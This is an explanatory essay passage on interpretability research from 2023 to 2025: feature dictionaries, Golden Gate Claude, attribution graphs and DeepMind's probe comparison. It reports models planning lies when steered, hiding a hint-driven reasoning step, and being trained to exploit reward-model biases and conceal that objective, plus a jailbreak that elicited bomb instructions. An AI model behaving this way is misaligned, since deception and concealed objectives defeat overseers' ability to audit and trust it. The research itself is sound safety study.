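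There was some evidence for this by then. Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, relay a report that two papers on improving AI capabilities were motivated mainly by Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. Their other example, DeepMind's Chinchilla research on how to balance a model's size against its training data, is weaker because it did not require looking inside a model. One commenter on Soares's post had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved the capabilities of language models, both from the same laboratory.

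Shovelain and Mckernon also distinguish between helping people understand AI and helping AI understand AI. They consider the second much riskier, because a system that understands itself could more easily improve itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* did some of both, since Claude wrote explanations of features, but those features came from a model far simpler than Claude.

Another commenter on Soares's post argued that he underestimated the downsides of secrecy. A small group can keep a single big insight to itself without losing much. But if interpretability is mainly a set of tools, it improves when thousands of people use the tools, complain about them and fix small problems, as happened with cars and open-source programming libraries. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then easily look inside their models and did so.

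Whether this is a good trade depends on how much openness speeds up the research. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in five years, losing six months leaves four and a half, so openness would have to make researchers about 11% faster to make up for the lost time. That does not seem hard to achieve. However, this calculation covers only interpretability research, and anyone who needs the time to negotiate a treaty or solve other alignment problems would still lose six months. And if the field is at most a fiftieth of the way to where it needs to be, as Yudkowsky and Soares guess, even a 50% gain would do little to close the gap.

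The history of feature dictionaries gives the commenter some support. Sharkey and his colleagues posted interim reports, and other researchers partly replicated the results and moved on to a six-layer model before Anthropic published its paper. Anthropic then put its features online for anyone to browse, and Nanda released two trained autoencoders with a tutorial. Keeping all this private would probably have slowed the research, though nobody can say by how much.

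Another commenter on Soares's post worried that if the researchers most concerned about alignment keep their work secret, the fastest progress will come from teams that share everything and assume that more capable AI will turn out to be aligned.

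## May 2024: millions of features and Golden Gate Claude

*Towards Monosemanticity* had left open whether the dictionary method would work on a model that people use. On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it did, at least in part. They had trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that the company was offering to the public, and described features for Rosalind Franklin, immunology and bugs in computer code, among many others. That same week, Anthropic let anyone talk for a day to a version of the model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

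### One layer, three dictionaries

The researchers recorded activations halfway through the model, from the residual stream, which is the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. This list is shorter than a layer's list of neurons, so training an autoencoder on it takes less compute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain abstract concepts. Anthropic keeps the size of Claude 3 Sonnet secret, so outsiders can only guess how the number of features compares with the number of activations.

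| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A feature counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead features may be rare, since a feature that activates once in a hundred million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

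On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Each dictionary's reconstruction of the activations from those features explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The two larger dictionaries split old concepts into finer ones, as with San Francisco, and added new ones. Both had a group of earthquake features for which the researchers saw no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

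The training text contained no pictures and no conversations in the format people use with Claude, yet features that responded to a thing in text were often active on pictures of it. Templeton and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign, because features must keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs to be useful for judging whether a model is safe.

### How the team checked the labels

The researchers began with four features that seemed to have simple meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each feature's label matched about a thousand examples that activated it. The examples that activated a feature most strongly all matched its label well, and the match got worse as the activity weakened.

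"Scaling Monosemanticity" includes only a basic test of whether a feature is active every time its concept comes up. The researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in every language shown.

The researchers looked more closely at one feature for errors in code. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python code and on similar bugs in two other languages, but not on typos in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs. When the researchers set the feature to a high value on correct code, Claude reported a nonexistent error. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. This is good evidence that the feature represents code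 errors, because the label was based on when the feature was active and then correctly predicted the effects of changing it. The researchers suspected that many other features represent other kinds of error.

All of these features were hand-picked. For a fairer sample, the team compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to explain each one and predict its activity. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average, but neurons are hard to interpret, so this doesn't show that most features have a clear meaning. Anthropic nevertheless opened its announcement by saying it had identified how "millions of concepts" are represented inside the model. The team did put a thousand random features from each dictionary online so readers could judge for themselves.

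### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues steered the model by fixing the bridge feature at ten times the highest value they had seen in their data. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked about it, but with the feature turned up, it said that it was the bridge.

Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate".

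Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to play a part or retrained it. The company called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It was precise in that the researchers altered one feature out of millions, but it made the bridge turn up in answers to almost any question. One user complained that the model misread what people asked. Others wanted a slider to turn the feature down to a useful level.

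Steering was not new either. Neel Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's 2023 result, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen steering before. He was fairly sure this was the largest model he had seen anyone steer. He also credited Anthropic for the abstract features, but he considered it "a difference in degree not kind".

### Features for deception

Templeton and colleagues also searched for features connected with danger, and found ones for security holes in code, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, secrecy, seizing power, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Several of these changed Claude's behaviour as their labels suggested. With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security hole. With the secrecy feature set to five times its maximum, Claude planned in its notes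 to lie to the user.

In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky had complained that the available tools could not show whether a system was planning to kill people. The features for treacherous turns and for biding one's time could help only if they distinguish a model that is plotting from one that is reading about a plot, and nobody had tested whether they can. The texts on which the treacherous-turn feature was most active included complaints about companies that win over their customers and then bring in advertising. The feature for biding one's time responded to characters waiting for revenge. A model that predicts human writing needs some way to represent betrayal, so it is not surprising that such a feature exists.

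The paper distinguishes knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying, and it says the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". The researchers were more interested in when the features become active than in the fact that they exist.

Asking Claude about itself activated features related to destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. These labels might alarm someone who took them at face value, but Templeton and colleagues pointed out that the model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

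In one experiment, Claude did say something false. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, though a model of this kind can't do that. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it cannot forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

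In the discussion *Anthropic announces interpretability advances* on the forum LessWrong, one reader feared that finding an honesty feature would take sheer luck and that turning it up might have unacceptable side effects. The first fear may have been too strong, since Anthropic's team already had a candidate for such a feature. The second was reasonable, since results from a single kind of prompt are very little evidence of what the feature does on other prompts.

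### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues searched for a concept by giving the model a phrase that names it and taking the five most active features on the last token. Claude then explained each feature, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. A borough could fail this test even if the dictionary's copy of the activations contained all the relevant information, because several features can represent a concept together. They give the example of New York City, which could be identified by one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. The missing boroughs therefore show that someone looking for a concept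 by its label may not find it even when the model plainly has the concept, not that the dictionary lost 40% of what the model knows about London.

Whether a concept got its own feature depended strongly on how often its name appeared in the training text. Roughly, a concept had an even chance if its name appeared once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept named once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features to have the same chance.

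The compute needed to train such a dictionary grows faster than its size. Templeton and colleagues say that compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data, and that the data needed may itself grow in proportion to the number of features. A billion live features is about 83 times as many as 12 million. If the data did grow in proportion and the share of dead features stayed the same, training a dictionary for just one layer would take about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000, times as much compute.

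The researchers thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found. Finding all the features in all the layers with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had. They called this untenable and said the field must find far more efficient algorithms.

If a model spreads one concept over several layers, a dictionary for the middle layer cannot properly capture it, even with more computing power. The paper calls this problem very fundamental. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, thought it was one of the easiest ways for a safety strategy based on such tools to get people killed, because dangerous behaviour could end up in whatever parts of the model the tools do not cover.

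Anthropic disclosed most of this publicly. It said in its announcement that the features were a small subset of the model's concepts and that finding a full set would be prohibitively expensive. But those statements came near the end, after the Golden Gate Bridge and scam email examples and the claim to a first detailed look inside the model.

### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Just over two weeks later, on 6 June, OpenAI announced 16 million features for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took activations from one layer about five-sixths of the way through the model. They used the Top-K design, changed how training starts, and added a term to the training objective that makes dead features active again.

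Only 7% of their features were dead, which left about 15 million live ones, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Anthropic could have avoided many of the dead features in its largest dictionary.

Gao and colleagues also showed how much a coverage figure depends on the measure used. This dictionary scored 98.2% on the kind of measure that had given Bricken and colleagues their 79% in 2023. But the baseline for that measure is a model with the activations set to zero, and zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction of the activations can score well.

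They preferred to measure the loss in terms of computing power, which gave the one-tenth figure that Sharkey and colleagues later cited. Both figures describe the same dictionary, and a company seeking publicity could have chosen the first.

They also warned about an illusion of interpretability. A feature may be active only at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automatic grader still gives a high score to the explanation that it is active on every use of "stop". This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

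OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) is blunter than Anthropic's announcement. It acknowledges that many features are hard to interpret and that OpenAI had no good way to check its interpretations. It adds that mapping all of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noted that two of the paper's authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the past month. They had led the Superalignment team, which did the work. OpenAI had disbanded the team by mid-June.

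### What people said at the time

Responses to either dictionary from Yudkowsky or MIRI in 2024 are hard to find. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) describes an organisation busy trying to persuade policymakers and the public that governments must shut down the development of the most advanced AI. Its communications staff were considering a new website and a book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI was arguing that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence. MIRI was also parting with its team of mathematical alignment researchers, because Yudkowsky and Soares had come to doubt that such work could produce significant results in time. These priorities fit a belief that technical research was too slow, but they do not show what anyone at MIRI thought of Golden Gate Claude.

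The most detailed response from someone with similar worries came from Mowshowitz, who had agreed with most of *AGI Ruin*. He called the paper mostly good news. He was pleased that the method could find things nobody had thought to look for, and he saw no reason it couldn't scale further if size was the only obstacle. But he worried that people would overestimate the progress it represented, when the field was still "far behind schedule".

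Mowshowitz also collected other people's reactions. Olah, the head of Anthropic's interpretability team, was "honestly kind of shocked we're here". The *New York Times* covered the paper on the day it came out and quoted Olah as saying "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", though he added that many other challenges lay ahead. Mowshowitz found the newspaper's account reasonably accurate but feared it made the result look bigger than it was.

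The sharpest criticism came from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had written a long series on interpretability. On 5 May he had listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper might do, each with a probability. He was confident of three: people would inspect features and find them coherent (99%), the team would steer with hand-picked features (95%), and it would give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task (80%). The other seven were more demanding, and included finding and fixing a harmful behaviour at least as well as rival methods could (25%), detecting unusual inputs such as attempts to break a model's safeguards (15%), and making arbitrary changes to a model's behaviour, rather than changes chosen after looking at the features (5%).

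Casper judged in *EIS XIII* (2024), published the same day as the paper, that Anthropic had done the first three and none of the rest. He praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said it fell short of his expectations, with a score of −0.74.

That number falls modestly short of Casper's predictions. His ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected the paper to do 3.74 of the ten things on average, and it did three. Those three were exactly the ones he had considered likely. But if the predictions were independent, his probabilities implied a two-in-three chance that the paper would also manage at least one of the seven harder tasks. His stronger argument does not depend on the score.

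He argued that Anthropic kept presenting attractive examples and never tested its tools against the alternatives on a practical task. In a reply to a reader, he said a proper test would mean choosing a set of changes to a model beforehand, making them with a dictionary, and comparing the results with those from other ways of editing or retraining a model. He began to suspect that "safety washing", meaning research presented as safety work for the sake of reputation, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. He also partly blamed the company's publicity for Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the black box problem was solved. Nanda and others replied that Andreessen Horowitz had lied and that nobody had misled it.

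Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard. In his view, Casper was asking whether the technique beat competing techniques, while Anthropic was testing whether it worked at all on a large model, which only a company with such a model could do. He was confident that the team cared about safety, but he agreed that the overall presentation made it too easy for people to draw wild conclusions.

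He also expected most of the missing achievements within a year. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* would resolve yes if at least eight were achieved by late May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved no, although the person who ran it presumed that answer and gave others only a few days to object. Casper had little evidence for his suspicion about motives. His demand for practical comparisons looks better in hindsight, and researchers ran such comparisons in 2025.

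### The bridge feature at ordinary strength

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 LessWrong post, objected to the name of the bridge feature. It compared naming the feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". The writer, whose own team had trained sparse autoencoders, cited Anthropic's chart of how well examples matched the label at each activation strength. In the median case where the feature was active at all, Claude 3 Opus had rated the text as irrelevant to the bridge. The writer roughly estimated from the chart that the label fitted fewer than 10% of the active cases.

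Templeton and colleagues had themselves said that features are less specific when weakly active. They suggested that strength may partly reflect how closely a text is related to the bridge, since the bridge feature is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. They also suggested that features might interfere with one another or that the dictionary might be imperfect. They were not too concerned, because the strongest activity has the most effect on what the model does.

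This is a fair defence of the label, but it doesn't help someone who wants an alarm. If a feature for some dangerous concept is active on 1,000 tokens and the label fits only the strongest 100, an alarm that sounds whenever the feature is active will be wrong nine times out of ten. A threshold removes most of the false alarms but also misses any real case in which the feature is only weakly active. The post's author made this point about shutting down an AI whenever its code-error feature became active.

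A commenter who had worked with the author replied that a simple count exaggerates the problem, since removing weak activity harms the model's predictions less than removing strong activity. Weighting each case by its strength would be better. But the commenter agreed that weak activity matters. It might even matter for safety, because deception could in principle consist of several features that are each only slightly active.

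*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also compared the safety features Anthropic had listed for its smallest and largest dictionaries. Of the 22 from the smallest, only seven seemed to have a counterpart in the list for the largest. The author took this as evidence that the method doesn't reliably find the same features twice. Another commenter objected that Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive, and the author found that plausible. The count is weak evidence because a feature can exist in a dictionary without appearing on a published list.

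### From steering to understanding

Anthropic said that being able to find and alter features made it "more confident that we're beginning to understand how large language models really work". The experiments support this cautious claim. The researchers named the bridge feature based on texts in which it was active. When they turned it up in conversations where it had been inactive, the model talked about the bridge. It could easily have produced nonsense or kept talking about something else.

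The software developer John Pressman gave another reason to value the result, in a comment that Mowshowitz strongly endorsed. When researchers build a steering direction from their own examples, they impose their own concepts on the model. A dictionary comes from the model's activations without anyone choosing the concepts first, so it gives some evidence about how the model itself categorises things. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's guess that the contents of such models are very alien, but it is limited, because people notice the features they recognise, and OpenAI found many features with no clear pattern.

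Golden Gate Claude falls far short of showing that researchers understand Claude. Steering did not require a dictionary of features, since directions built from a few examples sometimes worked just as well.

The experiment also set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside the range in which the model ever uses it. In ordinary text, the feature's activity was usually weak and often had nothing to do with the bridge. The experiment shows how the model behaves when someone forces the feature to an extreme value, but it is much weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use.

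The researchers also did not always know what changing a feature would do. When they set a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, at one point saying that it should be eliminated from the internet. They found this unnerving and could explain it afterwards as a sort of internal conflict, but an engineer who understood the mechanism would have predicted it.

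The paper came closest to explaining a mechanism when the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played. Claude correctly answered Sacramento. The researchers then switched off each active feature in turn and found that the five most important to the answer were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked for his team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features hardly mattered, as one would expect.

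The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer, so looking only at the strongest features would have given a poor idea of how Claude reached it. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked and said that on some other prompts the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps. Even so, the example added real understanding, which came from testing how features contribute to an answer. Making Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge required no such testing.

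### From an incomplete dictionary to a failed method

The largest dictionary's incompleteness does not show that the method cannot work. Some of the gaps were clearly engineering problems. OpenAI cut the share of dead features to 7% within weeks of Anthropic reporting 65%. On its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team reported trying the Top-K design and another recent one, and confirmed that both were significantly better than the older kind. A cost estimate that assumes current techniques is a poor guide to costs with the techniques of a few years later.

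What people want the dictionary for also matters. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that anyone who cares about a particular feature should train the autoencoder on many texts that contain it. The commenter's own team had trained one only on chess data, and all its features were about chess. A laboratory that wants to detect when a model is helping with biological weapons might do well with a small, specialized dictionary that has no features for the London boroughs.

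Such a dictionary would not meet Payor's demand for a tool that also catches dangers nobody has thought of. That may take a nearly full set of features, and nobody knows how many features that would be. Commenters on the same post made rough guesses for a model of Claude 3 Sonnet's presumed size. One squared the likely length of the residual stream to get 67 million, and another got 500 million from the amount of information such a model might memorise. OpenAI's estimate for leading models is higher, at "billions or trillions".

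Some of Gao and colleagues' measurements also suggest that size alone will not be enough. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Their formula for the error fitted the data much better when it included some error that adding features would never remove. They did not know what caused this remaining error. It might be random noise, which would be harmless, or structure in the activations that does not consist of sparse features and that a dictionary of any size would fail to describe.

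So the better argument against the method relies on problems that larger dictionaries do not reduce: concepts spread across layers, structure that features may not capture, and the lack of any direct test of whether a dictionary is right. Templeton and colleagues listed the first and last of these and did not think them hopeless, but the pessimists had not claimed that they were. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that Olah would do too little too late, and that view is compatible with every result of May and June 2024.

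## 2025: circuit tracing, disappointing dictionaries and narrower aims

The feature dictionaries of 2024 listed concepts in a model but didn't show how the model used them to reach an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for finding the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that dictionaries had done worse than a much simpler tool on a practical task, and that it would put less work into them.

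### What an attribution graph is

Claude completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps behind one output. Its nodes are mostly features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raises or lowers others.

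To draw an attribution graph, researchers need features that can replace part of the model's computation. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point in the model. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the activations entering each layer and predicts the outputs of the neurons in that layer and later ones, so its features can replace those neurons. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

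1. The researchers run Claude on a prompt and swap its neurons for the transcoder's features. Wherever the features get the neurons' output wrong, they add an error node to make up the difference, so the final output matches Claude's exactly. Nobody can interpret the error nodes.
2. They hold attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, fixed at the values it had on this prompt.
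3. Each feature's input is now a simple sum. Every active feature that feeds into it contributes its own activation multiplied by a weight, and the arrow between the two records this product.
4. They delete the nodes and arrows that hardly affect the output. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
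6. They test the result on Claude itself by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In a made-up example, a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards a Texas feature, so it contributes 3. If the other inputs contribute 1 in total, the Texas feature receives 4, and three-quarters of that comes from the Dallas feature.

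In the real graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

### Adding 36 and 59

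Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes, some rough and one exact. The rough routes estimate the size of the sum. In one, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The exact route uses only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

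The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, and the feature is active only if this input is positive. Suppose that a single feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that adds up to 5, and write f(a, b) for its input. Then

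f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model therefore needs a step in between.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen features. When they reversed those for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They warned against reading too much into that last digit, because reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would end in 2. But both answers stayed in the nineties while the last digit changed, so the routes seem to be separate.

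The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995, and the feature helped Claude predict it. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature's label was correct, since the label came from simple sums but also predicted the effect of the swap in a citation.

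When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that people can't learn what is going on inside a model from its outputs, although this case doesn't involve deception. The result gives less support to his guess that a model's thoughts are too alien to understand, because anyone can follow Claude's method once it is written down, even though few people add this way on paper.

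### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it complete the couplet. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one word at a time, they had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The rabbit features then helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison, and finally "rabbit" itself.

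When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a feature for "green", found in another poem, also changed the last word, but only when they added it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" and "green", and Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

In 2022 Payor said that researchers would have to watch concepts move through a large network accurately enough to notice a plan against its operators. The rabbit experiment lets people watch a concept move through a model that the public was using, and the concept is part of a plan of sorts. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They could not tell whether Claude hadn't planned the others or the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word.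 Anyone searching for a plan to deceive people would face the same uncertainty whenever they found nothing.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and they wrote that even in these they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

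Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the gaps, mostly on a smaller model with 18 layers. When they ran that model with features in place of neurons and without error nodes, its most likely next token matched the original's half the time. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy words. In one representative graph, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back through features to the words of the prompt, while the other 39% started in error nodes. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model's.

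The graphs also cannot show why information moved between tokens, only what moved, because the researchers hold attention fixed. In one experiment, a user asked Claude to calculate 5 times the cosine of 23,423 and suggested that the answer was 4. Claude cannot work out that cosine directly. It gave 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph shows that it got this number by working backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5. An auditor would want to know that a model's written reasoning hides a step like this. But the graph doesn't show why Claude used the hint at all, since that depends on attention.

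A graph also omits features that should have been active but were not. In another experiment, a user tricked Claude into spelling "bomb" from the initials of other words and starting to explain how to make one. Claude refused only in its next sentence. To find out why the refusal came so late, the researchers had to compare the graph with those for other prompts. They guessed that Claude had written "bomb" without connecting it to the request for instructions. When they amplified a feature for making bombs at that word, Claude could refuse at once, which supports their guess.

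Lindsey and colleagues saw "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that mattered, and they did not claim it was ready for checking whether a model is safe. They said that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that there was none. Nobody knows how often the method would catch a dangerous model, but suppose, for illustration, that half of all models are dangerous and that a search catches a quarter of those and never flags a safe one. Out of 200 models, 100 safe ones and 75 dangerous ones would pass. A model that passed would have a 43% chance of being dangerous, compared with 50% before the search.

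### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic also tested auditing directly that month, in a harder version of the game that Olah's team had played with image networks. Sam Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, which was to exploit any biases in reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores answers as a substitute for human judgment, and developers often use one to train language models.

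The team first trained the model on invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study, describing biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that ended with a rhyme about the poem itself. Further training then taught the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also became more likely to act on the others, such as the one about poems, although the team never trained it to do so. It had apparently learned the general objective rather than separate habits.

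Anthropic then asked several teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that more than one team succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

In 2019 Hubinger warned that auditing works only if the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. This audit was harder than Olah's original game because the model concealed its objective when asked about it. But the audit did not test Hubinger's condition, because the model was trained to conceal its objective in its answers, not to disguise its activations.

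It is also unclear how much the audit depended on looking inside the model. In a later forum discussion, Marks wrote that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, was a good baseline in the auditing game. People who can search the training data for strange material may not need to examine activations at all. Marks concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised, which made interpretability as a whole somewhat less important.

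Lindsey and colleagues studied the same model with a transcoder of 10 million features and found one that represented the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. When they suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability that the model would add a rhyme about a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. After listing some law schools, the model urged the user to vote or to call the emergency services in 98% of samples before the features were suppressed and in 6% afterwards.

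An auditor could use this result by listing the features active whenever a model talks to a user and looking for anything strange. But the way the team planted the objective probably made it easier to find. The researchers trained the transcoder on data that included the invented documents, which described the biases in plain language. If a model developed a goal by itself, there might be no such documents describing it.

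Even here, the bias features explained only part of the model's behavior. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model's output was chocolate, but the bias features contributed little to that answer. Training had mostly tied chocolate directly to recipes, so an auditor who watched only the bias features would have missed most of the cause.

### Dictionaries against linear probes

In 2024 Casper had complained that Anthropic never compared dictionaries with the alternatives on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such a comparison by trying to detect when a user of Gemma 2, one of the company's language models, wanted to do something harmful. They compared features from a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe trained directly on the activations.

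They expected the dictionary to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data, and these may disappear when the prompts change. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on such differences.

The team trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of other kinds. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and used different jailbreaks in the test than in training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as one that quoted a harmful request and asked only how many words the request contained.

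The best single feature could not separate the harmful from the harmless prompts even in the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's copy of the activations to find out what the dictionary had lost. The score in the first row below is the probability that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

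| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a probe on the model's activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when using the original dictionary's copy | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop when using the further-trained dictionary's copy | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 in the wrong order using the original dictionary's copy of the activations, compared with about one in 1,000 using the activations themselves. The model's activations therefore contained information about harmful intent that was lost in the dictionary's copy. The loss was too small to matter on familiar prompts, so a team that tested only those would not have noticed it.

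The dictionary did help the team find flaws in the data. While looking at which features best separated the two sets of prompts, they noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and some similar flaws, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to dictionaries. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same project, describes how promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing once the researchers had found a strong alternative, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win". Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this project and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

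Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They said that their own result alone would not have changed their course, but other groups had reported similar disappointments when using dictionaries to steer models or make them forget things. If dictionaries were a big step forward, the team argued, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they outperform other methods. The team thought dictionaries would probably not transform the field soon and might never do so, and said the same of transcoders, which Anthropic was using to trace circuits. They still expected dictionaries to help people investigate puzzling behaviour, and left open the possibility of returning to them.

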